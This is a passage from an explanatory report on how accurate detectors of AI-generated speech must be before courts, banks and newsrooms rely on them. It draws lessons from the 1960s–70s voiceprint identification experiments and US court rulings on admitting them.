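# How reliable detectors of AI-generated speech need to be before institutions rely on them

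## What does a detector of AI-generated speech report?

A detector of AI-generated speech is a program that takes an audio recording and returns a score for how likely it is that a machine produced the speech. Telephone menus have used synthetic voices since the late 1990s, but callers could usually tell, so there was little need for detectors. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes a long series of gains in naturalness, the latest of which means that synthetic speech can now sometimes pass for a human voice. Courts, banks, newsrooms and election authorities therefore have to deal with recordings of disputed origin, and a detector's score is one of the few pieces of evidence they can get quickly.

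In this report, synthetic speech means speech that a machine produced or altered, including a clone of a real person's voice. A genuine recording is one of a human speaking, with no machine-generated speech in it.

### How a voice is cloned

Many recent voice-cloning systems work by continuing a sample of speech. A neural audio codec, a type of model first developed to compress sound, turns a recording into a string of codes. A second model, of the same design as those that write text, learns from a very large collection of transcribed speech to predict each code from the transcript and the codes before it. To clone a voice, the user supplies a short sample of it and a new text. The model continues the sample as though the same person were reading the new text aloud, and a decoder turns the new codes back into sound. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained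 Reward* (2025) explains that the model needs no further training on the target speaker.

VALL-E, the most prominent system of this design, was trained on 50,000 hours of speech and imitates a voice from a sample of about three seconds. A sample that short does not capture everything about a voice. King notes that VALL-E could not reproduce Scottish accents, and suspects that it can only produce the kinds of speech in its training data.

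Commercial services have made voice cloning cheap. In January 2024, Democratic voters in New Hampshire, estimated to number in the tens of thousands, received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the audio used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

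Other techniques start from existing speech. Voice conversion takes one person's speech and produces the same words in another person's voice. Its developers report delays of well under a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a live call. Speech editing regenerates only the words in a recording that the user has changed in its transcript.

### How a detector is built

Developers start with a collection of recordings labelled "genuine" or "synthetic". The detector has two parts. A feature extractor turns the sound into numbers, called features, and a classifier combines them into one score. Older detectors computed the features with formulas that speech engineers worked out by hand, some of which are still useful. Newer detectors mostly use a neural network that has already learned the general patterns of human speech from large amounts of it. The network produces a new set of features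 for roughly every fiftieth of a second of sound. Training then adjusts the classifier, and often the feature extractor too, until the synthetic recordings in the collection tend to score high and the genuine ones low.

Nobody tells the program what to look for, so developers do not automatically know what the score depends on. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors that shared a feature extractor and had similar error rates. They identified which moments in 100 recordings affected each detector's score, and three researchers then described what they heard and saw in those moments. The score from the detector called AASIST depended largely on silences and background sound, and unusually clean silence raised it. Another detector responded to individual speech sounds, such as a robotic "s". The third depended heavily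 on word endings and missing frequency bands. The detectors often classified the same recording as synthetic for unrelated reasons. All three also tended to wrongly give high scores to heavily compressed genuine recordings, like those from a poor phone line.

The score measures how much more a recording resembles the synthetic examples in the training collection than the genuine ones, based on whatever features the detector learned to use. Often those features are faint traces that the last stage of synthesis leaves in the sound. King points out that ordinary internet calls may soon use the same neural codecs as voice-cloning systems, in which case genuine speech would contain such traces too.

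### From a score to a decision

To turn a detector's score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the user treats a recording as synthetic. The user can then make two kinds of error, a false alarm (treating a genuine recording as synthetic) or a miss (treating a synthetic recording as genuine).

Suppose a user tests a detector on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 synthetic recordings, and the detector gives each one a score on an open-ended scale. The counts below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

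| Threshold | Genuine, called genuine | Genuine, called synthetic (false alarms) | Synthetic, called synthetic | Synthetic, called genuine (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 990 | 10 |
| 5 | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| 8 | 995 | 5 | 780 | 220 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 cuts the false alarms from 50 to 5 but lets another 170 synthetic recordings through. Lowering it does the reverse. Every row describes the same detector, and only a better one could reduce both errors at once. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports the share of genuine speech that a detector flags when no more than 1 percent of fakes may pass, which is a useful measure for banks that identify customers by voice. In the invented example, a bank with that limit has to use the top row and turns away a fifth of its genuine callers.

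Researchers usually compare detectors by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are the same. Here that threshold is 5 and the equal error rate is 5 percent. This measure lets researchers rank detectors without deciding which error is worse. But a user who cares more about one error will choose a different threshold, where neither error rate matches the equal error rate. At a threshold of 8, for example, the false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent and the miss rate is 22 percent.

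Researchers find the equal-error threshold after the fact, on recordings whose origin they know, and they find a new one for each set of test recordings. A user has to fix one threshold in advance and apply it to whatever arrives, which is why *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, treats equal error rates as over-optimistic about real use. Suppose the recordings now come over a bad phone line that adds 2 points to every score, whether the recording is genuine or synthetic. The recordings still rank in the same order by score, so the equal error rate is still 5 percent, but its threshold has moved from 5 to 7. A user who stays at 5 now gets the counts in the top row, with four times as many false alarms as before.

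Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any change to the scores that keeps them in the same order leaves the equal error rate unchanged, because for every threshold on the old scores, some threshold on the new scores divides the recordings the same way. The detector they studied had an equal error rate of 11.2 percent on an unfamiliar collection, but at the threshold carried over from its home benchmark, it rejected 78.7 percent of the collection's genuine recordings. Staněk and colleagues shifted scores in the other direction, toward genuine, by replacing most of what AASIST's feature extractor recorded about silent stretches with the average silence of genuine recordings. The equal error rate rose only from 4.06 to 5.08 percent, but at the old threshold the detector missed almost every synthetic recording.

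Many researchers use "miss" and "false alarm" in the opposite sense from this report, so readers of the technical literature should check which error each term refers to. These researchers think of a detector as accepting genuine speech, so they call a rejected genuine recording a "miss" and an accepted fake a "false alarm". *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) uses the terms this way.

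### Who spoke, and whether a human spoke at all

The identity question is who is speaking, and the origin question is whether a human spoke at all. Before voice cloning, identifying the speaker normally also established that a human had spoken, and people still tend to confuse the two. Barrington and colleagues tested each question on a separate group of listeners, using clones of 220 speakers. Listeners who heard a clone alongside a real recording of the same speaker judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. Listeners who had to say whether a voice was real or AI-generated recognized clones as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

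Professional examiners can also match a cloned voice to the real speaker without noticing that the recording is synthetic. When a court wants to know whether a suspect is the speaker on a recording, an examiner compares it with known speech of the suspect and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the speaker is the same than if the speakers differ. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practicing Czech examiner twenty recordings to analyze with the usual tools. The four genuine ones received ratios between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four complete clones from ElevenLabs received 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither, despite knowing that some of the recordings were synthetic. Strong support for "same speaker" therefore doesn't establish that the speaker said the words, though one examiner and twenty recordings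 are too few to show how often this would happen in casework.

A detector's score is evidence only about whether speech is AI-generated, not about who spoke or whether anyone meant to deceive. A recording of a human impersonator is genuine human speech, so a detector that gives it a low score is correct, even though the person being imitated never said those words. A high score doesn't establish deceit, since people who have lost their voices to motor neurone disease speak through clones of them, and film companies dub with synthetic speech.

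Even that question may not have a single answer for a whole recording. In a partial fake, synthetic speech replaces some of the words or sentences in a genuine recording. Speech editing makes partial fakes easy to produce. They suit a forger because most of the voice, the room and the background noise are real, and changing a "not" or a sum of money may be enough. Malinka and colleagues included recordings in which one sentence out of four was synthetic. The four made with ElevenLabs all received likelihood ratios within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner flagged only one of them. The ratios probably fell within that range because each covers a whole recording, three quarters of which really was the speaker.

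A single detector score for a long recording may not reflect a change to only part of it. The detector that Zhou and Wang tested takes in about four seconds of sound and crops anything longer, so a replaced word outside those four seconds could not affect the score. A user who suspects a partial fake has to score the recording piece by piece, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

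### Four ways of relying on a score

The least demanding use of a detector is sorting recordings for human review. A newsroom with more audio than its staff can check might run all of it through a detector and review the highest-scoring recordings first. This requires only that synthetic recordings tend to rank above genuine ones, which is roughly what an equal error rate measures. A false alarm wastes some staff time, but a miss is worse because the recording may never reach a reviewer. Because people are unreliable at identifying synthetic speech by ear, reviewers also need a better method, such as tracing where the recording came from.

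There is no time for review when software has to block a call or a payment, so the threshold must be set beforehand and applied while the caller is still on the line. Barrington and colleagues observe that most detection methods work on finished recordings and that detection during live calls remains technically hard. Either kind of error does immediate harm, because a false alarm locks a customer out of an account and a miss can let a criminal empty it. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), criminals reportedly imitated a German energy executive's voice in 2019 and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer about $240,000.

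When a fact-checker tells the public that a recording is fake, the claim is about that particular recording and is hard to take back. Before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fabricated recording seemed to capture an opposition leader discussing how to manipulate the vote. A fact-checker who wrongly accepts such a recording as real helps the forger, while one who wrongly calls a real recording fake gives a politician expert support for denying it. Correcting that second mistake after polling day does little to repair the damage.

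Proof in court also concerns a single recording, but there the other side can question the method. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, object that most detectors are black boxes that output only a score, so an expert witness can't explain the conclusion and the opposing lawyer has little to cross-examine. Unlike payment software, a forensic expert can decline to reach a conclusion. Malinka and colleagues recommend doing so unless the laboratory has tested the detector on recordings of known origin made under conditions like those of the case, and has established what its scores mean under those conditions.

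### The voiceprint precedent

Courts have faced a similar claim before. From the 1960s, experts compared spectrograms, pictures of sound that became known as voiceprints, and testified that two recordings came from the same speaker. As with detectors, jurors could not check the technical reading of speech for themselves, and courts were asked to trust a method outside the laboratory because of its results inside it. Lawrence Kersta, the method's chief promoter, reported 99.65 percent correct identification in 1962. Voiceprint examiners tried to identify the speaker, whereas detectors try to determine whether speech is AI-generated. A more important difference is that human voices in general do not evolve to escape the examiner. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes how much a voice varies with mood, health and age, and how speakers can disguise it on purpose, but a sound test of examiners would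 still have been informative a decade later. Speech generators keep changing, and King expects some developers to design them specifically to hide the traces that detectors pick up. He also cites experiments in which almost trivial changes to a generator were enough to defeat some detectors that had trained on its output. A detector's error rate therefore applies to the generators in the test, and it can go out of date even if the detector does not change.

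## How accurate was voiceprint identification when it was tested?

In tests of voiceprint identification between 1962 and 1972, people matched voices by comparing spectrograms. Reported error rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. The tasks varied widely, and the lowest error rates came from tasks that had little in common with police work.

### What a spectrogram shows

A spectrogram is a graph of a few seconds of sound, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. The darker a point, the more energy the sound has at that moment and frequency. A vowel appears as a stack of dark horizontal bars, called formants, at the frequencies the speaker's throat and mouth amplify. Fine vertical lines mark the separate pulses of the vocal cords.

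In the 1960s a machine called a sound spectrograph drew these graphs. Hennessy (1970), in *An Analysis of Voiceprint Identification*, explains that the operator recorded about 2.4 seconds of speech on magnetic tape, which the machine replayed 400 times in 80 seconds. On each pass a filter let through one narrow band of frequencies, and a stylus drew a line across the paper, darker where the sound in that band was stronger. The filter then moved up to the next band.

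During the Second World War, the US government asked Bell Telephone Laboratories for a way to recognize German radio operators by voice, so that it could follow their units' movements. The scientists never found a reliable one. They did find that people could learn to read words from spectrograms, and they hoped this would let deaf people use the telephone. Lawrence Kersta, one of the scientists, later returned to identifying speakers.

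A display that is good for reading words isn't necessarily good for telling speakers apart. Stanford Research Institute's *Summary Review of Procedures for Speaker Recognition* (1970) points out that the spectrograph's designers did not try to bring out differences between speakers. Its filters were also a compromise, since a narrow filter separates neighboring frequencies but blurs the timing of sounds, and a wide one does the opposite. Two slightly different utterances could therefore produce spectrograms that nobody could tell apart. In 1967, the phoneticians Peter Ladefoged and Ralph Vanderslice had published very similar spectrograms of the word "you" from two arbitrarily chosen speakers.

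Nobody says a word exactly the same way twice, even twice in a row. Voiceprint identification can work only if different people's versions of a word differ more than one person's repetitions do. Kersta believed that they always do, because everyone has a unique combination of anatomy and speaking habits. Experiments were needed to test whether he was right and whether the difference was large enough for an examiner to see.

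### How an examiner compared two voices

An examiner needed the same words in both recordings, usually very common ones such as "the", "you" and "it". Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, the report of a federally funded project that ran from 1968 to 1970, describes the usual procedure when there were several known voices. The examiner quickly scanned all the spectrograms and discarded the known voices that looked nothing like the unknown one. The examiner then folded each remaining spectrogram and laid it over the unknown one to look for similarities. If the choice was still unclear, the examiner counted the points of similarity and chose the known voice with the most. These points included the height and slope of the formants, the length of sounds, and the patterns of consonants such as "s".

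Kersta taught his students to look for similarities and disregard differences, on the assumption that the differences were ordinary variation in one person's speech. That assumption is safe only if the examiner already knows the two voices belong to the same person. There was no agreed number of similarities that made a match. Jones (1973), in *Evidence vel non The Non Sense of Voiceprint Identification*, found that Kersta had given the minimum as 16 points on one occasion and 20 on another, without indicating how he had arrived at either number.

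In the main experiments, examiners worked from spectrograms alone, but in real cases they also listened to the recordings. Morrison and Thompson (2017) report in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* that experts argued in the early 1970s over whether examiners should only look at spectrograms or also listen, and that the combined method prevailed. Examiners listened partly to check that both spectrograms showed the same sounds. The Michigan State Police give the example of two spectrograms labelled "the", where one speaker said "thee" and the other "thuh". Later examiners also switched rapidly between the two recordings, phrase by phrase, to compare the voices by ear.

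The examiner then combined the two impressions into one opinion. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas listed seven possible opinions: identification, probable identification, possible identification, inconclusive, possible elimination, probable elimination, and elimination. No formula converted what the examiner saw and heard into one of these opinions.

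### Kersta's sorting tests

Kersta published his best-known experiment in *Nature* in 1962. His examiners were eight high-school girls with a week's training, who worked in pairs. Each pair sorted a shuffled pack of spectrograms into one pile per speaker. All the spectrograms in a pack were of the same word, which 5, 9 or 12 people had each said four times. According to Hennessy, the examiners put about 0.8 percent of the spectrograms in the wrong pile when the speakers had said the word by itself, and 1 percent when Kersta had taken it from running speech. The 99.65 percent accuracy that made the method famous matches the lowest error rate in Hennessy's table for ordinary spectrograms, 0.35 percent.

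The task gave the girls a lot of help. They knew how many speakers there were and that each had contributed the same number of spectrograms, so they could tell that a pile of five was wrong. They also had four examples of every voice to compare, while an examiner in a criminal case has to decide whether a particular suspect made a particular call. Kersta never published his procedures in enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment exactly. Another early account of sorting tests, *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962), gives a somewhat lower figure, more than 97 percent right out of about 25,000 decisions.

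Kersta's other experiments were a little closer to identification. In one, the girls received spectrograms of five words from one speaker and had to find the same speaker among fifty. Their error rate was again below 1 percent. But when five fingerprint experts did the same task after a week's training, their error rate was 6.6 percent. Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist at Michigan State University, later tested nine of Kersta's trainees on a similar task and found an error rate of about 6 percent, with individual rates ranging from 0 to 14 percent. So even under Kersta's conditions, accuracy depended heavily on who was using the method.

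Kersta also tested thirty pairs of identical twins. Examiners saw a spectrogram from each twin and had to say which twin had produced a third spectrogram. They were right 84 percent of the time for girls and 90 percent for boys. Kersta took this as evidence that even twins have distinct voices, and the examiners clearly did see some difference, since guessing would have been right half the time. But they still picked the wrong twin in 10 to 16 percent of trials, when the voices were similar and they had only two to choose from.

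### Changing the words around the word

In 1967, Young and Campbell tested whether Kersta's result would hold when people said the test words in ordinary sentences. Their ten examiners were doctoral students and assistant professors in speech pathology and audiology who already knew how to read spectrograms. The examiners had only five speakers to choose from. After about two hours of training, they identified the speaker of a word said by itself 78.4 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 37.3 percent when they had to match the words "you" and "it" between different sentences. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and two of the ten examiners scored exactly that.

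Young and Campbell gave two reasons for the drop. Words in running speech are shorter, so there is less to compare. Neighboring sounds also change how a word looks on the voiceprint, because the tongue starts moving toward the next sound before it finishes the last one. In their test, these effects outweighed whatever was constant in a person's voice.

Hennessy raised some fair objections. The training was short, and the examiners had practiced only on isolated words before matching words in sentences. They may also have looked for the wrong features, since Kersta had not published a full account of the ones his examiners used. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often an experienced examiner would have been wrong. It does show that accuracy on isolated words can't be used to predict accuracy on running speech, which is what recordings of criminals contain.

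### Adding strangers to the test

In all these tests, the right speaker was among the candidates. Researchers call this a closed test. It is easier than an open test because an examiner who sees no good match can still pick the closest one, and will often be right. In an open test the speaker may be missing, so the examiner must also decide whether anyone matches. Police work resembles an open test because the suspect may be innocent.

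In 1968, Stevens and three colleagues ran both closed and open tests in which the same six college students identified speakers once from spectrograms and once by listening. Hennessy gives the error rates for ordinary closed tests as 28 percent by eye and 18 percent by ear. In the open tests, the students had reference samples from eight speakers and judged 32 test samples, some of them from other people. When 4 of the 32 came from other people, the students wrongly matched those samples to one of the eight speakers 31 percent of the time by eye and 6 percent by ear. When 16 came from other people, the rate by eye rose to 47 percent.

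A tendency to match strangers is an examiner's most dangerous failing, because the stranger in a real case is an innocent suspect. As the Stanford Research Institute acknowledges, the students had very little training, and experts should do better. But it is harder to dismiss the finding that the students were more accurate by ear than by eye, since they were untrained in both. Supporters of spectrograms had presented them as a more objective replacement for ordinary listening.

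### Tosi's 35,000 trials

The Michigan State Police commissioned Tosi to settle the matter, with money from the US Department of Justice. His study, published in a journal in 1972, was by far the largest test of the method. He and his colleagues recorded 250 men, drawn at random from about 25,000 male students at Michigan State University, and trained 29 examiners for about a month. The examiners worked alone or in panels of two or three and used only spectrograms. They had to reach a decision in every trial, and took about 15 minutes on average.

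Tosi varied six conditions: how many times each speaker repeated a word, how the speech was recorded (directly, by telephone, or by telephone from a noisy place), whether the words were isolated or in sentences, the number of known speakers (10, 20 or 40), whether the recordings came from the same session or different ones, and whether the test was closed or open. Nine panels tested every combination four times with nine test words and four more times with six, for a total of 34,992 trials.

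The examiners were right about 91 percent of the time overall. The telephone and the number of repetitions made no significant difference. In the first half of the study, which used nine words, the other conditions did:

- Accuracy was 94.5 percent in closed tests and 90.1 percent in open ones.
- It was 95.2 percent when both recordings came from the same session, and about 88 percent when the unknown voice came from a later session.
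- It was about 96 percent for isolated words, 92.4 percent for words in the same sentence, and 86.6 percent for words in different sentences.
- It fell from 93 percent with 10 known speakers to about 90 percent with 40.

The Michigan State Police also reported some of these combinations separately, because an average over all of them describes no case that an examiner would meet. In the table below, a false identification means the examiner picked the wrong person, and a false elimination means the examiner rejected every known speaker although one of them was the right person. The figures are percentages of trials.

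| Conditions | False identifications | False eliminations |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test, same session, isolated words | 0.51 | not possible |
| Open test, later session, same sentence | 4.22 | 10.13 |
| Open test, later session, different sentences | 6.43 | 11.83 |
| As in the row above, only trials where the speaker was present | 5.35 | 23.66 |

The conditions and error rate in the top row are both close to Kersta's. Tosi's team concluded that they had confirmed his figures, which is true only for conditions like his. In real cases, the police record a suspect some time after the crime, and the suspect may be the wrong person. The middle rows resemble those cases, and their total error rate was 14 to 18 percent, around thirty times the rate in the top row.

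The bottom row shows that even these figures can mislead. The right speaker was present in only half of the open trials, so examiners could make a false elimination only in that half. In those trials, with words from different sentences, they missed the right speaker nearly a quarter of the time. In the other half, every known speaker was innocent. For the two halves to average 6.43 percent, examiners must have picked an innocent speaker in about 7.5 percent of the trials in that second half.

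Most errors under these conditions were false eliminations, which are less harmful in a criminal trial than false identifications. The Michigan State Police expected a false identification rate of 5 to 6 percent and a false elimination rate of 10 to 12 percent.

### What the critics said about Tosi's study

The Acoustical Society of America had been uneasy about voiceprints since 1966, and its committee on speech asked six of its members to review the evidence. Denes, Bolt and colleagues (1970) published the review, *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*, before Tosi had finished. They concluded that the existing results could not establish how reliable the method was, and they rejected Kersta's comparison with fingerprints. The fine ridges of a finger form before birth and stay the same for life, whereas a voice changes from one utterance to the next. A poor recording can also alter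 the patterns that an examiner measures, while a bad fingerprint is usually just smudged or incomplete.

In 1973 the same six scientists examined Tosi's results and kept to their conclusion. Jones reports that they thought the study was valuable. But the error rate had more than doubled when the recordings came from different sessions, and more than doubled again when the words came from different sentences instead of being spoken alone. The scientists inferred that anything likely to change the sound of a voice would probably lead to more errors. Tosi had tested only a few such things, and had not tested fear, stress, illness, different rooms, poor recording equipment or disguised voices. All his speakers were men, and the later recordings were made at most about a month after the first ones.

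The critics also noticed that false identifications increased when there was a delay between recordings, which Tosi did not explain. Examiners, like detectors of synthetic speech, have a threshold. Theirs is the degree of similarity they count as a match, and it is unwritten. If that threshold stays the same, a delay should make people harder to recognize, but it shouldn't make them easier to mistake for somebody else. Perhaps the examiners found fewer close matches and began to accept weaker ones. Nobody could check, because the examiners had no explicit rule for what counted as a match, and different panels often disagreed about the same spectrograms.

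The choice of speakers was also disputed. The Michigan State Police argued that students at one university were a very similar group, so a handful of suspects in a real case would be no harder to tell apart. Ladefoged, who had cautiously come to support the method after reading Tosi's results, was less sure. In a letter that Jones quotes, he pointed out that 250 students would have come from many different backgrounds, whereas suspects might belong to one neighborhood gang or have dropped out of the same school. Their voices could be much more alike, and no one knew how much more often examiners would confuse them.

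Tosi replied that the critics had no experience of real examinations and had ignored how professionals worked. A professional examiner could listen to the voices as well as look at the voiceprints, ask for more recordings, and take as long as necessary. Professionals had more training than Tosi's volunteers, some of whom had become bored and careless, and they knew that a mistake could ruin somebody's life. Most importantly, a professional did not have to give a definite answer. The Michigan examiners allowed themselves five opinions, including "unable to reach a conclusion".

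Tosi's results gave some support to that last point. His examiners rated their confidence after every trial, and they had been uncertain about roughly 60 percent of their wrong answers. Declining those trials would have cut their errors from 14–18 percent of trials to about 6 or 7 percent. They would also have had to give up any correct answers they had been unsure of. The remaining errors would have been the most troubling, because the examiners had been confident in them.

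The other claims were plausible but untested. The six scientists answered that Tosi had no data on how often professionals were wrong, how much caution reduced their errors, or how much listening helped. The experiment by Stevens and his colleagues suggests that listening should help. But Koenig (1993), in *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification*, estimated from earlier research that people comparing unfamiliar voices by ear would be right only about 78 to 83 percent of the time on most investigative recordings.

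### Why casework could not supply the missing error rate

Professionals' case records may give some evidence of how well they did, which the laboratory tests could not show. By the end of the project, the voice unit of the Michigan State Police had examined 673 voices from real investigations. It identified 105 people, eliminated 172, and gave no definite opinion on the other 396, or 59 percent. Thirty of the people it identified later confessed or made admissions that agreed with the identification. The police found no proof that the unit had ever identified the wrong person.

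In 1986 Bruce Koenig, an FBI agent, published a much larger survey, covering 2,000 comparisons by the bureau's examiners. The examiners had reached a decision in only 696, or 34.8 percent. Koenig counted one of the 318 identifications and two of the 378 eliminations as false, which gives error rates of 0.31 and 0.53 percent. These rates are far lower than any that Tosi found under realistic conditions, and Koenig expected them to be minimums.

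Some of the improvement may be real. The FBI's examiners were experienced, listened to the recordings, and declined to decide nearly two-thirds of the comparisons, presumably including the hardest ones. Deciding only the easy cases should produce a low error rate, but that rate applies only to those cases. A court or detective told of an error rate below 1 percent may not realize that the examiners gave no answer in most comparisons.

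The more serious problem is that undiscovered errors can't be counted. A researcher running an experiment knows who was speaking, but in an investigation that is usually what is in dispute, so the examiner's opinion can be checked only against other evidence, which may be weak or may not exist. A detective who already suspects someone has little reason to question an identification that agrees, and a person the examiner wrongly eliminates may drop out of the investigation. Police also tend to submit the voices of people they have some reason to suspect, so many identifications would be correct even if the examiner were not very good. The critics had made the central objection to Tosi in 1973, that agreement with police evidence is not a reliable test of whether an identification is right.

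In one of Kersta's own cases, a mistake came to light only through luck and the accused man's own investigation. New York police had recorded calls from an unknown man to a known gambler, and Kersta identified the caller as a police inspector. The inspector told a grand jury that he remembered no such call. He was accused of evasion and lost his rank. Six months later, he and his lawyer found a former detective who was willing to record a call to police headquarters. Kersta's laboratory compared that recording with the original and identified the former detective as the caller, so at least one of its two identifications had to be wrong.

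Disagreement between examiners can also reveal an error, though not who made it. Koenig describes a Los Angeles threat case, decided in 1992, in which three certified examiners identified the suspect with high confidence and two other certified examiners ruled the suspect out, so at least two of the five were wrong. If only one of them had examined the recordings, as would happen in most cases, there would have been no sign of a problem.

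### The National Research Council report

In March 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study voiceprint identification. The academy's research council appointed eight experts in speech, acoustics, engineering and law, who published their report, *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification*, in February 1979. Koenig summarizes their findings in *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study*.

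The committee accepted that both listening and spectrograms provide some information about who is speaking. But it found that accuracy varied widely from case to case, depending on the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment, the examiner's skill, and even what the examiner knew about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the many possible combinations of these factors. The committee also concluded that researchers had not adequately established the method's basic assumption, that one person's speech varies less than, or differently from, the speech of different people.

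This finding was more useful than a single error rate would have been. The 0.51 percent and the 29 percent in Tosi's study were both correct, but a judge could not use either to estimate how likely an examiner was to be wrong about a worried suspect's voice on a bad phone line. To find out, someone would have had to test examiners on similar recordings whose speakers were known, while letting them work as they did in real cases. The committee wrote that error rates for testimony could be little more than "informed guesses", based on practical experience and fragments of research.

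The committee said that anyone considering the method should answer three questions: what its error rate is, whether that rate is low enough for the particular use, and whether an expert can explain the rate and the possible sources of error to a judge or jury. It regarded the second as a question of values, which scientists could not answer for a court. It doubted that anyone could yet answer the first for most real cases, and thought that properly explaining the uncertainty might be impossible, or at least unwieldy or very expensive.

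The committee called for a national research program on speech and voice identification, and for objective standards by which a national body could test and certify examiners. The examiners' own association already certified its members, but the committee thought it represented too narrow a group for this job. The committee also recommended that examiners meanwhile make full use of existing knowledge that could improve their work. If a court admitted voiceprint testimony, it wanted the expert to explain the method's limits clearly so that jurors would not give the testimony too much weight.

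The committee took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprint evidence at all, leaving that decision to judges and legislators. The FBI continued to compare voices to guide investigations but would not provide expert testimony about the results.

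## Why did courts accept voiceprints, and why did they stop?

American courts never agreed about voiceprints. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which 22 admitted voiceprint evidence and 15 excluded it. In 1967 a military appeals court accepted it as support for other evidence. The next year a California appeals court rejected it because a judge could take Lawrence Kersta's claims only "on faith". More courts began to admit it once Oscar Tosi published his results in 1971, and some still admitted it two decades after the National Research Council's critical report of 1979.

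Judges on both sides had read much the same experiments. They disagreed mainly about who should evaluate them: scientists, the judge or the jury.

### Two tests for scientific evidence

A trial judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. If the judge admits the testimony, the jurors decide how much weight to give it.

The older test for new scientific methods comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judge finds out what scientists in that field think of the method instead of evaluating the science directly. Nearly all the state courts that ruled on voiceprints in the 1970s used this test or a similar one.

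The newer test comes from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Rule 702 originally let a qualified expert testify whenever specialized knowledge would help the jury. In *Daubert* the Supreme Court held that federal judges must also check for themselves that the expert's methods are scientifically valid. They consider the method's known or potential error rate, whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, and whether there are standards for using it. General acceptance is now only one factor. Since 2000, Rule 702 has also required that the testimony rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. States can choose their own test, and some have kept *Frye*.

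Some lawyers wanted no special test. The textbook *McCormick on Evidence* recommended admitting any relevant conclusion from a qualified expert unless there was a particular reason to exclude it. Giansiracusa supported this approach in *Voiceprints in the Courtroom* (1979), arguing that it had adequate safeguards and that courts already applied it to most other scientific evidence.

### Whose acceptance counted

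Under *Frye*, the result depended on whom the court counted as part of the "field". Most speech scientists were unconvinced by voiceprints, but most people who made a living from them supported their use.

In *Hodo v. Superior Court* (1973), the California Court of Appeal required voiceprints to be accepted only by specialists familiar with the technique. Tosi was asked whether scientists in acoustics, linguistics and related fields generally accepted the method, and replied that it was new, "so the answer would be no". After more questions, he said that everyone familiar with the technique accepted it. The judges reconciled these answers using a rule from a case about Nalline, a drug used to test people for narcotics. Most doctors had never dealt with the Nalline test, so the court in that case had required acceptance only by the specialists who had.

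Hennessey (1975), writing for the highest court in Massachusetts in *Commonwealth v. Lykus*, followed the same reasoning. But the comparison with Nalline is weak. Doctors outside that specialty didn't know the Nalline test, and nobody testified against it, whereas the speech scientists who opposed voiceprints had read the experiments and published detailed objections.

In *United States v. Addison* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether scientists accepted voiceprint identification. An anonymous call had brought a police sergeant to a place where two men approached his car and one of them shot him. Ernest Nash, who ran the Michigan State Police's voice unit, identified one of the defendants as the caller. The trial judge let the jury hear this identification because he found it reliable, but the appeals court ruled that he should have asked whether scientists accepted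 the method. The prosecution's best evidence that they did was testimony from Peter Ladefoged, who had once opposed it. He described only an "abatement of skepticism" among scientists, and had written that the error rate for the general population was unknown. The court held that the voiceprint should have been excluded, but upheld the convictions because the sergeant had arrested both men less than two weeks before the shooting and recognized them.

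In *People v. Kelly* (1976), an extortion case that reached the California Supreme Court, Nash was the only witness on whether scientists accepted the method. The court doubted that one witness could speak for a whole scientific community. It also objected that Nash had "virtually built his career" on voiceprints and that he was a technician and police officer, not a scientist. Nash himself had acknowledged that the people who accepted the method were mainly examiners who worked for government agencies. The court reversed the conviction because the prosecution probably couldn't have proved its case without his testimony.

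Maryland's highest court dealt most directly with whose acceptance counted in *Reed v. State* (1978). The trial judge had limited the field to people who had worked or experimented with voiceprints, and acknowledged that speech and hearing scientists in general probably didn't accept them. Judge Eldridge, writing for the majority, held that this limit defeated the purpose of the test, because a scientist with the right training can judge an experiment without having run one like it. Even the narrower group was divided. Tosi knew of fewer than ten people who had experimented or published on the subject without working in it professionally, and about half of them opposed the method. A defense expert testified that speech scientists at a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America had voted 42 to 0 against it. Three of the judges dissented.

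The broader definition is the better one, because people who doubt a technique rarely make a career of it.

### Whether a jury could sort it out

In *United States v. Williams* (1978), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, admitted a voiceprint against a man accused of selling heroin. His lawyers listed 17 scientists who opposed using voiceprints in court and 10 who favored it. The judges refused to decide by "counting (scientific) noses". They observed that support was strong among scientists who had worked with spectrograms and weak among the rest, so whether scientists accepted voiceprints seemed to depend on which field the court chose.

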